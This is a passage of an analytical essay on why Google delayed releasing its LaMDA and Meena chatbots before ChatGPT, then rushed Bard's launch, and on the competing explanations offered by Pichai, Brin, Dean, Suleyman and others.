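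This seems to support Dean's argument, since the error harmed no user but cost shareholders a lot of money. But the presentation had also disappointed investors because it gave no details of when AI answers would reach Search, a day after Microsoft had shown them in Bing. Investors feared both that Google was careless and that it was late, and nobody can say how much each fear contributed to the fall in the share price. Google's spokesperson said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

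Employees called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "comically short-sighted", according to TechRadar's *Google leaks suggest we’re on a ‘long journey’ to reliable search chatbots*. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said Google had hesitated to turn the technology into a product because "it didn't think it was really ready", ITPro reported, but he thought it worked well as a demonstration.

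The following week Pichai emailed every employee to ask for two to four hours of help with testing. He called the moment "uncomfortably exciting", according to Business Insider. "Some of our most successful products were not first to market," he wrote, according to CMSWire, adding that they had earned users' trust over time. This would have been a good argument for waiting longer, but Pichai used it to reassure employees just after Google had decided to move faster.

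### Opening Bard to the public

Google also began to separate Bard from Search. At another all-hands meeting, on 2 March, an employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that sounded human but were bad at keeping to facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied, "Bard is not search." He described it as a creative companion but conceded that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search". Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reported that the answer confused employees, because executives had promoted the technology's place in search before the announcement and leaders had since asked them to rewrite Bard's wrong answers.

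Google opened Bard on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release, to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waitlist. This time Google deliberately showed a mistake in its announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Hsiao and Collins warned that such models can present false information confidently and reproduce stereotypes. Google also told users in a pop-up that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right. It limited the length of conversations, often offered several drafts of a reply, and added a "Google it" button for checking answers in Search.

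Pichai told employees in a memo that about 80,000 of them had helped test Bard, along with 10,000 outsiders. "Things will go wrong," he added. On Bard's first day, a security researcher asked it about the Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's advertising business, and it replied that it hoped the court would break up Google's monopoly. Prakash (2023) reported both the memo and the reply in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. A Google spokesperson said Bard should not endorse a particular view on subjective topics.

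Bloomberg's investigation, published a month later, described more serious faults. Before the launch, one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it.

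People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in March stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled it. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In her statement, she did not deny that her reviewers had advised against a launch.

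Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Bloomberg noted that the responsible AI team had lost at least three people in January's layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. The screenshots show that Bard gave some dangerous answers, but not how often, and Bloomberg did not report a comparable test of ChatGPT.

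### What had changed

A better model could have justified the reversal, and Google told the Wall Street Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. That is plausible, but neither of its Bard announcements included a score. Google also chose a small model for Bard, and Pichai said soon after the launch, "We clearly have more capable models," according to The Decoder. In Google's published tests of LaMDA, the smaller untuned models were less grounded than the largest one, so using a smaller model probably did not make Bard more truthful. The idea of using such models to answer searches also predated the reversal. Reid said Google had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022.

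Some safeguards were new. Far more people tested Bard than in a normal internal trial, and the waitlist limited how many could run into its mistakes. But a pop-up, a cap on conversation length and a link to Search require no scientific advance, and Google could probably have added them to LaMDA in 2021. The testing also came late, since Google promised a public release on the same day it announced the outside trial. Testers could improve Bard but had little chance of stopping its launch.

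Public tolerance of chatbot errors had changed more. Before ChatGPT, Google could only guess whether people would accept a general chatbot that made things up, but by January 2023 it knew that many would. Pichai said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that Google had known how capable OpenAI's team was but was surprised by users' response to ChatGPT. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment", though investors were less forgiving of Bard's telescope error.

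According to Fox Business, Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, because there was "a lot of excitement" about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. This came close to admitting that Google had changed its standard, since it did not say that Bard had passed the tests LaMDA had failed. Competition explains the change. Dean's argument covered the damage a bad answer could do but left out the damage from offering no chatbot, which had been small while no large rival had one. After ChatGPT, the damage from waiting was large and growing, though a wrong answer could still hurt Google as much as before. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering Bing as a replacement for Google search on its devices. Gennai had suggested the lower fairness threshold in December, two months before any outside tester had used Bard.

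## Was the caution wise? The explanations and the arguments since 2023

Competition explains why Google stopped waiting in December 2022, but not the delay before then. People who built its chatbots or ran the company have since blamed the delay on toxic output, fear of embarrassment, the threat to Search and a failure to see what chatbots were good for. Few of them are neutral, since Pichai is defending his own decision and two of the critics now work for competitors.

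### Pichai's account

Pichai gave his fullest explanation on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* covered it on 10 April 2026. He rejected the common story that Google invented the Transformer and then left it unused. He said that its researchers had wanted better translation, and that Google soon used the design in Search through the language models BERT and MUM. He credited those models with some of the period's biggest improvements in search quality.

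Pichai said Google had also conceived the same product as ChatGPT. "It was LaMDA," he said. Google had constrained LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, he explained, because the company had no end-to-end version trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He thought Google perhaps also had a higher bar for releasing a product because of its years of attention to search quality.

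He conceded that Google may have missed a signal. He said OpenAI was lucky to see its models at work on computer code through GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software. The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 may have been more obvious in code than in ordinary language.

He was imagining an alternative history when he said that in "the multiverse" Google probably shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". The remark is easy to misread as a statement about when Bard launched.

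His technical points fit the published record, since the LaMDA paper describes no RLHF. He did not say which version he saw or when. The fully fine-tuned model passed about 95% of Google's deliberately provocative safety tests, so he may have been remembering one with less fine-tuning. The lack of RLHF explains why Google could not release the model it had, but not why Google had not done the training, when it had the model and the chips and was already paying crowdworkers to rate replies. Toxicity is also a weak reason for refusing a few researchers access to Meena, since Google could have warned them. LaMDA's faults were probably real, and Google probably saw no need to hurry to fix them.

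### The threat to Search

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought, was among those at Google who wanted to release LaMDA. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said on a podcast, as ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reports. He recalled that probably half of his colleagues were "brutal skeptics" who thought it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would "undermine our search business", while the other half thought it was the future of search. Suleyman started his own company, Inflection AI, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so his account offers little evidence about Google's last months of hesitation. He has run Microsoft's AI work since early 2024.

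On 2 August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who spent six years at DeepMind and now leads engineering for OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote on X that DeepMind had built something like ChatGPT a year before OpenAI released it. According to IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, the product was first called LMChat. Sottiaux said the company held it back because it might compete with Search, and that Google barred DeepMind from releasing products that could disrupt its existing business.

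This is a fear of what economists call cannibalization, in which a company's new product takes customers or revenue from its existing one. Suppose a chatbot would bring in $10 billion a year, $8 billion of which Search would otherwise have earned. A startup that launched it would gain $10 billion, but Google would gain only $2 billion, which it would have to weigh against the computing costs and the damage from bad answers. Once a rival launches, however, waiting no longer protects the $8 billion, because Google starts to lose it whether or not it has its own chatbot.

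That explanation fits the timing of Google's reversal well, but so does reputational risk, since ChatGPT also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. The timing is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Some of Google's other decisions help show whether it was worried about safety or protecting its business. Letting researchers try Meena in 2020 would have cost Search almost no revenue, so fear of another Tay explains Google's refusal much better than cannibalization does. The rule Sottiaux described would have blocked even a perfectly safe chatbot. If he described it accurately, it is the best evidence that Google was protecting its business. But IT之家 cites no document or second witness, and the rule concerned DeepMind, not the team that built LaMDA.

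Google can reply that it never tried to keep language models out of Search. Pichai promised in 2021 to add LaMDA's abilities to Search, and by early 2022 employees were demonstrating search products with generated answers. This is a fair answer to the charge that Google suppressed the technology, but a weaker answer to Sottiaux, because a model inside Search keeps people near Google's advertisements and a separate chatbot may not.

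Pichai also told Cheeky Pint that the AI business was far from zero-sum. He said YouTube had done well since TikTok arrived, and Google was happy to run both Search and Gemini (formerly Bard) even where they overlapped. He added that the business could become zero-sum for a company whose products stopped evolving. He was speaking in 2026, after Search had survived ChatGPT, and his views then do not show what executives feared in 2021.

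### Embarrassment and underestimation

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blamed public relations for the delay. In October 2023 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that PR was "always top of mind for leaders" and that Tay's failure was still a concern for the project. He said OpenAI cared little about PR and was willing to release something reasonable and then work with its users. Nemade was convinced that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

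Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, more or less agreed. "We for sure messed up," he told an audience at Stanford in December 2025, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He said Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough when it published the design, had not invested enough in computing power to scale it up, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Brin had little to gain from criticizing his own company, so his admission deserves some weight. But it is easier for a Google founder to admit that the company was timid than that it was protecting a search monopoly, as the Justice Department had alleged.

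Jeff Dean later added another explanation, that Google had misjudged what people would do with a chatbot. He gave it in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview seems to date from December 2024, because Dean mentions Gemini 2 and a NeurIPS research conference held the week before. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) appears to repeat these remarks, which were by then about twenty months old.

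In December 2022 Dean had told employees about the risk to Google's reputation. He later acknowledged that Google had also judged chatbots by the wrong standard. He recalled that during the pandemic many employees, stuck at home, chatted with Meena over lunch. But Google looked at such models "from a search perspective". It wanted right answers 100% of the time, and the models fell far short of that and also said offensive things. Dean said Google failed to appreciate how useful they could be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet or summarising a text.

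This is hard to reconcile with the cannibalization story, since a company that sees its chatbot only as a bad search engine has little reason to fear it. Different people at Google may have believed different things. Suleyman remembers the sceptics arguing both that LaMDA would never be reliable and that it would damage Search. The product ideas Kantrowitz mentions from Nemade's team give some support to Dean's account. They included video-game characters with complex personalities and a bot that would phone you to get you out of an awkward situation, which are very different from the letters and summaries that Dean says people flocked to.

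Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, thinks being so close to the technology was part of the problem. In a spring 2026 interview for Cleo Abram's series Huge Conversations, he said people who build such a system are so aware of its flaws that they do not realise others will find uses for it anyway.

Fear of embarrassment best explains why Google refused to release Meena, and underestimation best explains why it left LaMDA's training unfinished. Some people were clearly thinking about protecting Search, but the claim that this was a fixed policy rests mainly on Sottiaux.

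### Did Google lose by waiting?

OpenAI still has more users. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet reported more than 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app. The monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month, so the gap is wider than it looks. If 60% of Gemini's monthly users opened it in any given week, which is only a guess, Gemini would have about half as many weekly users as OpenAI.

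*Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026) instead counts users of AI Mode, the chatbot that Google built into Search. More than a billion people were using it less than four months after that change, and Battelle therefore considers it the largest consumer AI application in the world. Many of those people never set out to use a chatbot and only typed a longer question into a box they already used. That makes the comparison with ChatGPT doubtful, but it also explains how Google could start late and still reach so many users, since it didn't have to persuade people to visit a new site, as OpenAI did.

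Google's models have risen and fallen in comparison with their rivals. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3 beat every rival in late 2025 and that OpenAI then declared a "code red" of its own. By August 2026 Google had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its strongest available model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis.

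Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from neglecting coding. One said Google had been preoccupied in the summer of 2025 with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Pichai thinks coding may also have been the clue Google missed before ChatGPT, so if the engineers are right, the company may have overlooked it twice.

Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, put Google six months behind in coding but argued that people who use AI in Google's email and documents will not care which model is best, as long as the features work. Dias (2026), in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, is less confident, arguing that Microsoft once had the data, chips and distribution to win too, and that Google's incentives may keep the company protecting Search when it should be disrupting it. The August reports predate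 Gemini 4, which by December was among the strongest public models.

Google's recovery shows that the delay did not ruin the company, but it may still have done a lot of damage. An earlier release could have won Google the place OpenAI took in 2022, or it could have caused a scandal that set Google back by years, as Tay did to Microsoft's reputation for chatbots. In Google's defence, nobody knew how large the demand was. Hassabis says even OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment, and Elad Gil, who interviewed Pichai alongside Collison, called the release "a little bit of a buried launch". But Google could easily have tested demand through the sort of public demo that De Freitas and Shazeer had requested.

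Brin's other regret, also expressed at Stanford, was launching Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, too early and with too much showmanship, including skydivers. After such a launch, he said, expenses and outside expectations grow until the company has to deliver by a date it may not be able to meet. He advised developing an idea fully first. That advice could support Google's caution with LaMDA, but it applies more directly to Bard, which Google announced publicly before outsiders had tested it. A small, quiet trial in 2021 would have avoided both of Brin's mistakes. Google's refusal to offer LaMDA to Assistant's 500 million users was defensible on commercial grounds, but its refusal to run small trials was much less so.

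### What users missed and what they were spared

If Google had released LaMDA to the public in 2021, people would have used a chatbot that often made unsupported claims and that Pichai, at some stage, found toxic. The reaction would probably have been something like the one to Bing's chatbot, whose inaccurate, misleading and sometimes weird replies drew much of the attention after its release. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a blog post about DeepMind's and OpenAI's strategies, called it "a little chilling" to see financial pressure force powerful technology out prematurely, and gave Bing as an example.

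Microsoft's experience with Bing's chatbot supports the view that Google's worries were realistic. It also suggests that a company could survive the problems Google feared, since Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running, although it had withdrawn Tay.

Google's delay postponed false answers from its chatbot by some months but did not prevent them. A month after Bard opened, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents confidently, were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved them (Fortune, 2023). If Google had held to Dean's standard of right answers every time, it would have kept waiting.

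The delay left people without help on the tasks Dean described, where mistakes are often easier to catch. Someone who asks for a letter about their dog knows the symptoms and can correct the draft, but a parent who asks for a dose of medicine usually cannot check the answer. Google could have offered LaMDA as a writing tool, with prominent warnings and refusals on medical questions, which its safety rules already covered. Some people would still have asked it for facts, as they later did with Bard, but the risk would have been smaller than in a search engine, and people would have had the help sooner.

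The delay mattered most before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, anyone who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT, which made things up too, so Google's last four months of waiting did little to deprive people of a chatbot or protect them from false answers.

### Restraint in a race

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, has praised the company's caution. He considered Google a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and made Google worry about its search business, according to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that "Google has acted very responsibly", OnMSFT reported. He had earlier expected Google to be much more careful than Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023).

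According to Engineers Ireland, Hinton also thought the two companies had become locked in a competition that might be impossible to stop. That qualifies his praise, because it means Google's restraint lasted only as long as its rivals' did.

In a simple model, the public gets its first capable chatbot as soon as some company is both able and willing to release one. If Google could have launched in late 2021 and OpenAI was ready in November 2022, Google's caution delayed the start of the race by about a year, and waiting longer could not have extended that delay.

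Google also helped close that gap. It published the Transformer design and later explained how it had built LaMDA. Ilya Sutskever, one of its researchers, had gone to OpenAI, as Brin recalled at Stanford. De Freitas, Shazeer and Suleyman all left frustrated and started companies that built chatbots. If a company withholds its products but shares its ideas and loses the people who want to build those products, its caution will mostly change which company leads.

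Patel asked Shazeer, who had returned to Google, whether the company should have kept the Transformer to itself. Shazeer answered that Google had probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, which often becomes clear from what other companies do. He and Dean said Google now publishes less and may withhold techniques it considers critical. Withholding techniques slows rivals but also leaves outside researchers with less to examine.

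Hassabis told Huge Conversations that he would have preferred scientists to work towards human-level AI together, in something like CERN, Europe's shared physics laboratory, even if it took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could have delivered benefits in medicine. Instead, he said, everyone is locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", and the United States and China are also competing with each other.

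He still sees advantages in public release. Progress is faster, people can get used to AI in steps, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. The last two are safety arguments for letting outsiders use a chatbot, but neither benefit depends on companies racing one another. A wider trial of LaMDA would have provided some of both.

Whether the delay was wise also depends on what Google did with the extra time. Hassabis worries most about people misusing powerful systems and about systems escaping human control. Google held LaMDA back mainly over offensive and false replies, and a year spent filtering those does little to reduce either danger. Governments and outside researchers could have used the year to prepare, but they could not try the system and had only Google's descriptions of it.

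A later dispute over military contracts shows the same limit on what one company can achieve alone. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google had dropped its pledge against building AI for weapons a year earlier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic kept its models out of work it objected to, but the Pentagon still had at least five other suppliers.

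Hassabis wants the leading laboratories, academics and government institutes to cooperate internationally on safety. An agreement to wait could delay a release longer than Google did alone, if every company able to make the product kept to it.
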